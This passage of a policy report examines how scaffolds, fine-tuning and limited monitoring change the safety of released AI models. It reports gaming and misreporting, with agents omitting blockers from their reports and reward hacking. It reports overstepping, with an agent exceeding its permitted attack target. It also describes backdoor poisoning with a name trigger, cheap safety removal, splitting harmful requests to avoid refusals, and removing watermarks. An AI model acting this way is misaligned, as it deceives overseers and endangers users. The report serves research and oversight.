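A chat service is also a system around a model, with its own standing instructions, moderation and search. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared ChatGPT's website with OpenAI's API, using the same model family, GPT-5.3 Instant, in both. They tested each with 198 questions from BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. They asked every question three times with web search on and three times with it off, which gave 4,812 responses in total.

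| Correct answers | API, no search | Website, no search | API, search | Website, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search made the model less accurate in all four comparisons. On SafetyBench, it lowered the API's accuracy by almost eight points, so the API went from scoring slightly higher than the website to scoring lower. The gaps between website and API were statistically significant on SafetyBench but not on BBQ, so the evidence that the access route affects accuracy is weaker than the evidence that search does.

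Some of the variation occurs even when the route stays the same. When Encarnación and colleagues asked the website each BBQ question three times with search on, it gave inconsistent answers to 21% of questions. Answers from different routes disagreed only 1.14 to 1.30 times as often as repeated answers from the same route. Only four BBQ questions ever produced a refusal, and for three of them the model refused in just one of three attempts, so someone who was refused could often get an answer by asking again.

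The two routes differed most in their sources. With search on in both, only about 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both sets of answers. A benchmark that records only the letter of the chosen multiple-choice answer would miss this difference, which matters to anyone relying on the links for medical or legal information. The study covers one company's product and only logged-out users, so it doesn't measure the effect of saved history or settings.

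### Teams of agents that divide the work

Benchmark questions take a model seconds to answer. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave agents longer jobs in which safety conflicted with a business goal. In one, agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

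The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which makes the lowest possible average

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445.

In one arm of the experiment, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a separate coding agent running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

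A firm could not have predicted these gaps from another task. When Srinivasan and colleagues asked for a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and between 12 and 17 points for the other four models.

An AI annotator then read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and found that teams tested the finished software on real data less often than single agents did, so they less often discovered that it was missing sick patients. When an agent in a team did notice, it was less likely to attempt a fix and more likely to treat the problem as somebody else's, which social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and 84% of that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted repairs. That figure probably overstates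 how much these behaviours explain, because the annotator knew how each run had turned out, though it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. Teams improved most when one coder was in charge of the whole product's safety, with authority to change anyone's files, and the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. This combination brought teams back to roughly the level of a single agent on the sepsis task with every model, and on the recommender with every model except Opus 4.6.

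These losses look far worse than the 0.8-point drop with Gringras's critic, although both scaffolds use several agents. One likely reason is that the model answering in Gringras's study always had the whole question, while each coder in the sepsis teams had an eighth of the job. Map-reduce divides work in a similar way. Neither study made this comparison directly, and the sepsis task was unusual in forcing a choice between lives and money. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models.

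### Scaffolds also change what a model can do

Changing the scaffold can affect a model's ability much more than it affects safety scores on average. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses two scaffolds. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows too long.

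ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapted one, which also cost less to run. The gap was widest at the "low" reasoning setting, where the model scored 17.5% with the standard scaffold and 98.0% with the adapted one. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the adapted scaffold in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard scaffold.

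Memory seems to account for much of the difference. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the test software had held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by discarding its reasoning after each step and cutting off the oldest part of a long history. OpenAI trains its models with that reasoning in place, and ChatGPT and Codex keep it. Other firms' agent software can have a similar effect. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% inside the company's own agent software, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's list.

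ARC Prize publishes the two kinds of result separately because the standard scaffold lets readers compare models on equal terms, while the adapted one is closer to what a paying customer gets. The adapted result matters more for safety, because a developer that tests for a dangerous ability using a scaffold without memory may record a low score and release a model that becomes far more capable once somebody adds memory.

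### How much comfort to take from small averages

Gringras's results offer some reassurance that agents in general are not less safe than bare models. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in whether an answer was safe, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Even for individual models, ReAct and the critic never changed the combined score by more than four points.

The ReAct result, however, comes from a very limited agent that had no access to the web, email or anybody's files. About three quarters of the runs with detailed logs contained no tool call, and in those the scaffold did little more than prompt the model to think before answering. The small effect therefore provides almost no evidence about agents that can send messages or run code for an hour.

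A software firm also needs the figure for the one model and scaffold it sells, not the average of six models. That figure could be a loss of 16.8 points, as with Opus, or a gain of 18.8, as with Llama. Gringras estimated how reliably a single combined safety score would carry over across these conditions, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to support a release decision.

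A firm only has to test the configuration it sells, on the harms that its product could cause, and a few hundred questions would reveal a drop as large as Opus's. Testing every configuration would take far more work. Gringras needed 60,000 answers to cover four simple scaffolds, counting the direct call, and a firm creates a new configuration whenever it rewrites its critic's instructions. Separate tests seem better justified than relying on averages, especially where a scaffold splits up the work. Developers could also include at least one scaffold that divides tasks in their own tests, as Gringras recommends.

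A model tested in its developer's own agent can perform better than it will in other agents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A firm that builds its own agent on the API would need to write and test similar instructions itself.

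### Dangerous abilities outside these studies

Gringras measured bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, but deliberately left out more dangerous properties because testing them could reveal new methods of attack. The study did not test whether scaffolds make models more useful for building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or for breaking into computers. It also did not cover attempts to gain power or scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Encarnación and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about bias and safety, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of games. Srinivasan and colleagues came closer to testing deliberate harm by requesting consulting proposals on evading sanctions and manipulating voters, but they scored the proposals' ethics, not whether the plans would work.

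Developers do use scaffolds when they test for some of these abilities. Gringras credits Anthropic with starting the practice, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and criticises the companies for not extending it to the ordinary benchmarks in their system cards. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face also prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether an agent facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and that the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. These results don't show how either model would behave in a customer's scaffold with different tools and permissions.

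There is reason to expect that scaffolds matter here too. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents. Gringras predicts that splitting a harmful request among workers could mean each receives only a harmless-looking piece and has no reason to refuse.

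## What happens to tested properties when others fine-tune the model?

Unlike adding a scaffold, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the developer's test results describe a somewhat different model from the one a modifier produces. Experiments since 2023 show that fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the new data are harmless, and that a narrow set of bad examples can change behaviour on subjects the data didn't cover. Neither effect occurs every time, and many modifiers turn a chat model into something much more limited.

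### How a small training run changes the whole model

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, grids of numbers that convert one list of numbers into another as the model processes text. During fine-tuning, the training software runs the model on an example, measures how far the answer is from the desired one (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this step many times.

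None of the old job applications in the hypothetical recruiting agent's training data contains a request for help with a weapon. The training loss is therefore the same whether or not the model still refuses such requests, and fine-tuning does nothing to preserve the refusals the developer tested.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so modifiers often use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which produces a kind of adapter. It freezes the original matrix W, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to the original:

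W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the number in W.

The arithmetic also shows why such a small addition can reach so far. At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input x, the matrix's output changes by

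BAx = b(a · x).

The direction of the change, b, is the same for every input, and only its size depends on how much x overlaps with a. If training on old hiring decisions pushes the model towards harsh, hasty judgements, it also pushes the model that way on a question about a lump in somebody's neck, to the extent that the model represents the two kinds of text alike. Higher ranks allow more directions, but 16 is still few for a matrix with thousands of columns.

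*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this view. It compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning, and found that the shifts on the training prompts were moderately to highly similar to those on the test questions. The researchers also tried different learning schedules, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

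### From harmless data to broad misbehaviour

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary, widely used datasets could weaken a model's safety training, though less than malicious data did. By then, Meta had released the weights of its Llama models and OpenAI was letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the data is harmless, whoever fine-tunes the model has no reason to look for damage. A firm that fine-tunes a model for better summaries and gets them probably never checks what the model now refuses.

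In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model narrowly on something bad, such as insecure computer code, could make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

Fine-tuning can change a model so much that its original test results no longer describe it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

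### When clean data makes bad data work

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which two precautions both fail when someone fine-tunes a model. One is inspecting each data file before using it, and the other is diluting a doubtful file with many good examples.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to answer only in German. They then had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael and kept only plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered 72.0% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt contained the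 name Michael, and none if it did not. Such a hidden response to a particular cue is called a backdoor, and the cue is its trigger.

This experiment relies on an effect Cloud and colleagues had already found, in which a model passes on a trait through unrelated data to a copy with the same starting weights. Two other experiments do not rely on it. In one, models that learned outdated bird names from an 1838 book began to answer general questions like someone from the 19th century. In the other, researchers trained a small image classifier on the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, 7. They then tested whether it misread other digits with the patch. The rates below are for prompts or images that contain the trigger.

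| Trait | Model | Poisoned examples only | Clean examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in German | Gemma-3-4b-it | 0% | 98.7% |
| 19th-century persona | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| 19th-century persona | Gemma-3-4b-it | at most 10.0% | 77.3% |
| Reads other digits as 7 | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Let u be the weight on the task and v the weight on the trigger, and let the poisoned examples require u + v = 1. Training also favours small weights. Suppose that relying on the trigger costs nine times as much, because one name is a fainter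 signal than the format of the whole prompt. Training then minimises

u² + 9v²,

which gives u = 0.9 and v = 0.1. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so it gets a push of only 0.1 towards German. Clean examples contain the task without the German, which forces u to 0. Now v has to be 1, and the push is ten times as strong.

More training doesn't explain the result. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture, it still gave no German answers, and with twenty times as many poisoned lists it gave them at most 4.0% of the time. EU law uses computing power to help decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties, but here it would have been a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour had changed.

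It is less clear how often this happens by accident. The researchers put the trigger in the data deliberately, and the German effect vanished when they removed it. Both language models were small, and Gemma learned German from 100,000 poisoned lists alone, reaching 74.0% in one run. But real datasets do contain accidental triggers. If the software firm bought old applications from a recruitment agency, each might carry the agency's name. A model trained only on those applications could pass the firm's tests, while one trained on them together with the firm's own records could learn the agency's prejudices and apply them wherever its name appeared.

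### Safeguards against side effects

Inoculation prompting is one defence used during training. Whoever fine-tunes the model adds an instruction that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour found in the training examples, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction and doesn't show it in normal use.

Clarke and colleagues tested this with examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the stated scoring rule instead of doing the task properly. They trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples in each run. When all 970 showed reward hacking under the inoculation prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to broader questions under that prompt were misaligned, about the same as before training. When only about 194 did, and the rest were the model's own normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%.

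The defence held under the normal prompt, where misalignment stayed close to the untrained model's level. But a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt brought back part of the bad behaviour. A business whose standing instructions happen to resemble the inoculation prompt could therefore trigger this behaviour, and tests with a standard assistant prompt would not reveal it.

Another option is to repair the model after fine-tuning. The researchers who trained Llama on risky financial advice tried steering, which adds a fixed push to a model's internal activity while it runs. Two ways of steering towards honesty raised honesty scores to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original model's, but 24.2% and 20.8% of answers were still misaligned. A firm that retested only honesty would have concluded that its model was better than the original.

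These methods are meant to prevent accidental loss of safeguards. Stopping someone who wants to remove the safeguards requires a different defence, and how hard that is depends on who holds the weights.

### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had more than 2 million public models by the end of 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Many descend from other models on the site. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and trained them further, merged them with others or quantised them, which means storing them less precisely so the model runs on cheaper hardware. A derived model is therefore not always a fine-tune. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of the models on Hugging Face. One example is IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146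 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 made directly from IBM's model, five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantised copies.

Alibaba's Qwen family has the most derivatives, but the totals vary. In August 2026, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Hugging Face's report that month, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. It counted 82,506 for Google's models. Part of the gap between the two Qwen totals may come from looser counting. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that in mid-2025 about 113,000 models used Qwen as their base, while over 200,000 mentioned it in their tags.

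*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter count that excludes models with five or fewer downloads and copies repackaged to run on personal computers. By that count, Qwen's share of new derivatives grew from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. When so many derivatives come from one family, a fault in that family can affect more of them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that hostile prompts tuned to defeat a parent model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts tuned on unrelated models. A derivative that has lost its parent's safeguards can therefore still have its parent's weaknesses.

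Most of these models have few users. About half of those on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. But the public counts exclude models that companies fine-tune for themselves and never upload.

Information about a model also gets lost as others adapt it. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the document that describes its uses, performance and risks, was on average about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Yet a buyer needs more information about the derivative than about the parent, because the original developer never tested the derivative.

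Licences changed in about 15% of the 320,065 parent–child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined, mostly towards fewer restrictions. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such terms. Some of these changes may breach the original licence. A firm that reads only the derivative's page wouldn't learn which uses Google had forbidden.

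The same study found that derivatives list fewer languages than their parents, with a strong drift towards English. This finding is only about labels. A derivative labelled "English" will usually still answer in French, but its maker may have tested it only in English.

### Products built on downloaded models

The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the House select committee on China published a joint report in November on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Its three examples are Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

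IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. The developers therefore have no customer records and no commercial contract to enforce, only the licence that came with the download.

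Anysphere sells its model Composer 2 under its own name, but built it on a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original model. Until then, a customer who wanted to look up that model's safety tests would not have known which model to search for.

The two chairs, both Republicans, are mainly worried about dependence on China. They compare the models to Huawei network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports this. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost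 immediately.

The chairs' point about tracing is stronger. Someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from, which is harder to do with a radio mast. This is true of models from any country, including the United States.

### Who can stop a fine-tuned model

When a customer fine-tunes through the developer's own service, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can inspect the training data, test the finished model before the customer gets it, and shut it down if something goes wrong. In 2023, Qi and colleagues observed that existing safeguards restricted harmful behaviour while a model was running but did not cover the risks of letting customers fine-tune it.

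Screening the data can miss problems. The lists of numbers in the German experiment would have looked harmless to any reviewer, and a search for German words would have found none. Testing the finished model is more direct, but testers would have found the problem only if they had tried the name Michael. The developer's more dependable advantage is that it can withdraw the model once somebody reports a problem.

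The developer can do none of this with downloaded weights. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it. If IBM found a serious fault in Granite 3.1, any models fine-tuned from it that shared the fault would keep it until their makers repeated the fine-tuning on a new base model. Some makers would never hear of the problem, and others would already have lost interest in the model.

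Someone with the weights can also remove safeguards deliberately. The foreword to the House report says a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip them from the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology considers the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives the report's figures: the model's refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. A criminal group could easily afford that, so a high refusal rate before release offers little assurance about what determined attackers can do with the weights afterwards.

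A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that someone who removes the model's refusals can get less of that material from it. An attacker would then have to obtain the material and train the model on it, which should be harder than removing the refusals. The developer has to make this decision before publishing the weights.

Permanence does help honest users. A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it, whereas the rented models in Facchini's investment study changed or disappeared within a year. A hospital that has tested a fine-tuned model on its own servers knows the same weights will be running next month.

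### Fine-tunes that narrow a model

Many fine-tuned models are made for a single routine task. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by Airbnb engineers Gibson and Elmalaha, describes a model that screens content for breaches of the company's rules on pricing and payment. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on hundreds of thousands of examples. Its F1 score rose from 0.563 to 0.902, about level with the best commercial models. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that break the rules, with recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags. The fine-tuned model typically takes 35 milliseconds and costs about a hundredth as much to run as the leading commercial models.

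The original Gemma can answer almost any question, but the screening model only returns a score for a single decision. Even if fine-tuning had removed every refusal, a user could not ask it for dangerous instructions, so most of the original model's safety tests no longer matter for this product. Quantised copies, another large group of derivatives, involve no new training data, and many of the poisoned datasets in Clarke and colleagues' experiments had little or no effect on their own. It would therefore be wrong to assume that all 151,448 Qwen derivatives are dangerous.

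However, the case for lower risk depends on the product's design, because Gibson and Elmalaha measured accuracy, speed and cost rather than safety. If Airbnb put the same weights into a chatbot, the lost refusals would matter again. Screening can also do harm, since a false alarm stops a host from publishing legitimate content. An overall F1 of 0.902 doesn't show whether false alarms are more common for some hosts, such as people writing in a second language.

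## Who can see what a released model is being used for?

Knowledge of how a released model is used is spread among those who train it, adapt it, run it and act on its answers. If Airbnb used the weights of its screening model in a chatbot, its engineers would know immediately, but Google, which trained the original Gemma, might never hear of it. Whoever runs the model can record what people ask it, while the people who act on its answers know more about the results. Regulators and researchers depend mostly on what companies tell them.

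### What each party can see

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides information about released models into three kinds. Integration and usage information covers which companies and industries build on a model, and how heavily they use it. Application usage information covers what people do with a finished product. Impact and incident information covers the consequences, from accidents and near misses to slow effects such as lost jobs.

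In the hypothetical hiring case, each party could see roughly the following.

| Party | Integration and usage | Application use | Incidents and impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software firm's account and number of requests | The text of requests, if it runs the model and its contract lets it look | Complaints that reach it |
| Cloud company, if it hosts the model | The same | The same, with similar limits | Outages |
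| Software firm (modifier) | Its list of subscribers | Scores, and which files recruiters open, if its product logs them | Complaints from subscribers |
| Haulage company (deployer) | Its own subscription | How its recruiters work with the ranking | Who got the job and who didn't |
| Recruiter (user) | Little | Their own habits | Little after the rejection |
| Regulator | What companies report or it demands | The same | Reported incidents and complaints |

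The developer would have no sign that the recruiter had stopped reading past the top twenty, because the same requests kept arriving. The software firm might notice unopened files, and the haulage company could ask the recruiter. The applicant, who bore the consequences, might not know that software had ranked them.

No single record would show that the agent disfavoured people with career gaps. Somebody would have to match the software firm's scores with the haulage company's rejections and then look for gaps in the CVs. Stein and colleagues want governments to arrange this kind of matching, since companies have little incentive to share what they know. They cite as a precedent the US Food and Drug Administration, which links population-wide monitoring of medicines to individual doctors' observations and can respond by adding a warning or withdrawing a drug.

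One proposal is for governments to start by requesting simple figures, such as how many requests a model handles from each industry and how many are for purposes like CV screening. Companies may object that competitors could use these figures to find market opportunities. But even rough counts would help a regulator, because a tenfold rise in CV screening would be a reason to examine that use more closely.

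### How Clio turns conversations into summaries

A developer with its own chat service has the text of millions of conversations, far more than its staff could read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses AI models to summarise these conversations. The system, now called Anthropic Insights, works in five steps.

1. A model reads each conversation and writes down a few attributes, such as what the user asked for, leaving out private details.
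2. Another model turns each description of a request into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for similar requests. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of k centres, moves every centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
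4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. A final model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

The system then arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse. If a recruiter pasted sixty CVs into Claude, staff might see a group called "Compare and rank job applicants", with no names of applicants or employers.

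The method costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, the final summaries contained no private information.

An accuracy of 94% is good enough for large categories, but the errors can badly distort small ones. If 100,000 conversations fall into 20 categories and the 6,000 misplaced ones spread evenly over the others, each category receives about 300 conversations that belong elsewhere. A category with 200 real conversations would keep 188 of them and appear to have about 500, so a rare use would look two and a half times as common as it is. Real errors won't spread so evenly, but they can still distort small categories.

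Mistakes can enter at every step. The first model may miss sarcasm or invent a detail, k-means may put an unusual request in a group where it doesn't belong, and a broad title may hide an important minority of uses. The size threshold also removes rare uses by design, including a single case of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues therefore treat the output as leads to check, and warn that it can't prove that something isn't happening. The output also doesn't show what people do after the conversation ends, which was what mattered in the recruiter's case.

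### Searching for abuse

Anthropic removes some of Clio's privacy protections when it uses Clio to look for abuse. It keeps small groups of conversations and skips the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. If a group looks suspicious, designated reviewers read the flagged conversations.

Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a spam network, which Anthropic banned. Another group of accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to produce sexual role-play. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude. Reselling makes monitoring harder in general, because the developer sees one customer where there may be hundreds of people with different purposes.

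Anthropic also runs classifiers, models that flag individual conversations for possible violations. Tamkin and colleagues compared the classifiers' flags with a second model's ratings of how worrying each group of conversations was. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged many requests for help with CVs, possibly because the personal details in a CV can look like an attempt to track somebody.

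Classifiers of this kind detect broken rules, and a change of use may not break any. If a developer permits hiring uses, its abuse monitoring is unlikely to flag a general chat assistant that has begun to screen applicants, even if it has barely been tested for that. Developers are more likely to find such uses by grouping conversations without deciding in advance what to look for. After Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024, it used Clio to group conversations in which Claude did so, and adjusted its safeguards based on the results.

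### Uses that the developer can't see

The results in the Clio paper cover individual users of Claude.ai, not business customers. Searches for abuse also cover some API traffic, but exclude certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with "zero retention" agreements, which keep their data out of the developer's records. A hospital or a bank has good reasons to want such an agreement, so some of the most serious uses of a model may be among the hardest for its developer to see.

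Developers also sell models through other companies' clouds. Mistral, for instance, has offered its Mistral Large model on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft receives the requests. Stein and colleagues note that hosts may analyse these requests anonymously for safety, but that their customers expect confidentiality. The developer may learn how much people use its model but little about what they use it for.

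Someone can also divide a task among several accounts. The spam case shows that a developer can sometimes connect accounts on its own service by finding similar requests. It can't do this across services because it doesn't have its rivals' records. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they could miss misuse spread across different companies' models.

When users download a model's weights, the developer may receive no records of how they use it. If they run the model on rented servers, a cloud company at least hosts it, but if they run it on their own machines, no one else has to know that it is running. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The original developers could not have learned this from their own usage records.

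Employers can also miss some of what their staff use AI for. NIST AI 800-4, the US government report by Rao and colleagues, describes staff who have approved AI tools at work but still ask a chatbot some questions through a personal account. The employer's logs then look complete but omit the uses it hasn't approved.

### Watermarks and model tracing

Outsiders who can't see the records can look for traces in a model's output. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In one common design, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, and nudges the model towards one half. Ordinary text lands in the favoured half about 50% of the time. Suppose watermarked text does so 70% of the time. A passage of 200 words would then contain 140 favoured words instead of the expected 100. The standard deviation is

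√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7,

so the excess is nearly six standard deviations, far too large to be luck. In a 20-word reply, the excess would be 4 words against a standard deviation of 2.2, which could well be chance. The recruiting agent returns only a score, and a single number leaves no room for a watermark.

Rewording a passage can weaken its watermark, and anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the watermarking software. Bengio and colleagues conclude that people can remove or forge watermarks with fairly simple changes, and that companies apply them inconsistently. Watermarks may still help researchers estimate how much machine-written text is in circulation, but they are weak evidence about any particular product, especially if its maker wants to avoid detection.

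Model tracing tries to identify the original model behind a product. This is easiest when the investigator has both sets of weights. If a modifier used low-rank adaptation at rank 16, subtracting the parent's matrix from the derivative's leaves

W′ − W = BA,

which has a rank of at most 16. Two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns from unrelated models would normally differ by something close to full rank, so the match would be unmistakable. Fine-tuning every weight doesn't leave this pattern, but the differences are usually small compared with those between unrelated models. A modifier can disguise the relationship by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the matrices without changing the answers, though an investigator can try to reverse this.

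Most commercial products don't publish their weights, so an investigator has to check whether a product's answers share unusual patterns or errors with those of a known model. This is weaker evidence than matching weights, but it can still prompt a disclosure, as it did when an outside developer identified the Moonshot model behind Cursor's Composer 2. Identifying the model reveals little about what people use the product for, because the same model could underlie both a coding tool and a companion app.

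### Why so little is public

Rao and colleagues collected obstacles to monitoring from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with the system, whether it is secure, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects society. Their report identifies many obstacles, but it can't show how common each one is because it is a collection of expert opinion.

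There are no agreed standards for what to measure, and a measure that suits one use often doesn't suit another. Logs from a complex system may be spread across many machines. Privacy promises to business customers can prevent a company from sharing the information it has. Monitoring also costs money, while competition rewards a quick release. Workshop participants could not agree on who should do the monitoring.

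One of the biggest gaps concerns how people change their behaviour around a system, such as a recruiter who gradually stops checking its ranking. Such changes came up proportionally more often in the workshops than in the published papers, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that researchers have neglected them.

Even with complete records, nobody can tell whether a model's use has departed from what was intended unless someone has written down the intended use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers document intended uses unevenly, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

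Companies also publish much less than they know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish, but the researchers had also rewritten many of the indicators, which may explain part of the fall.

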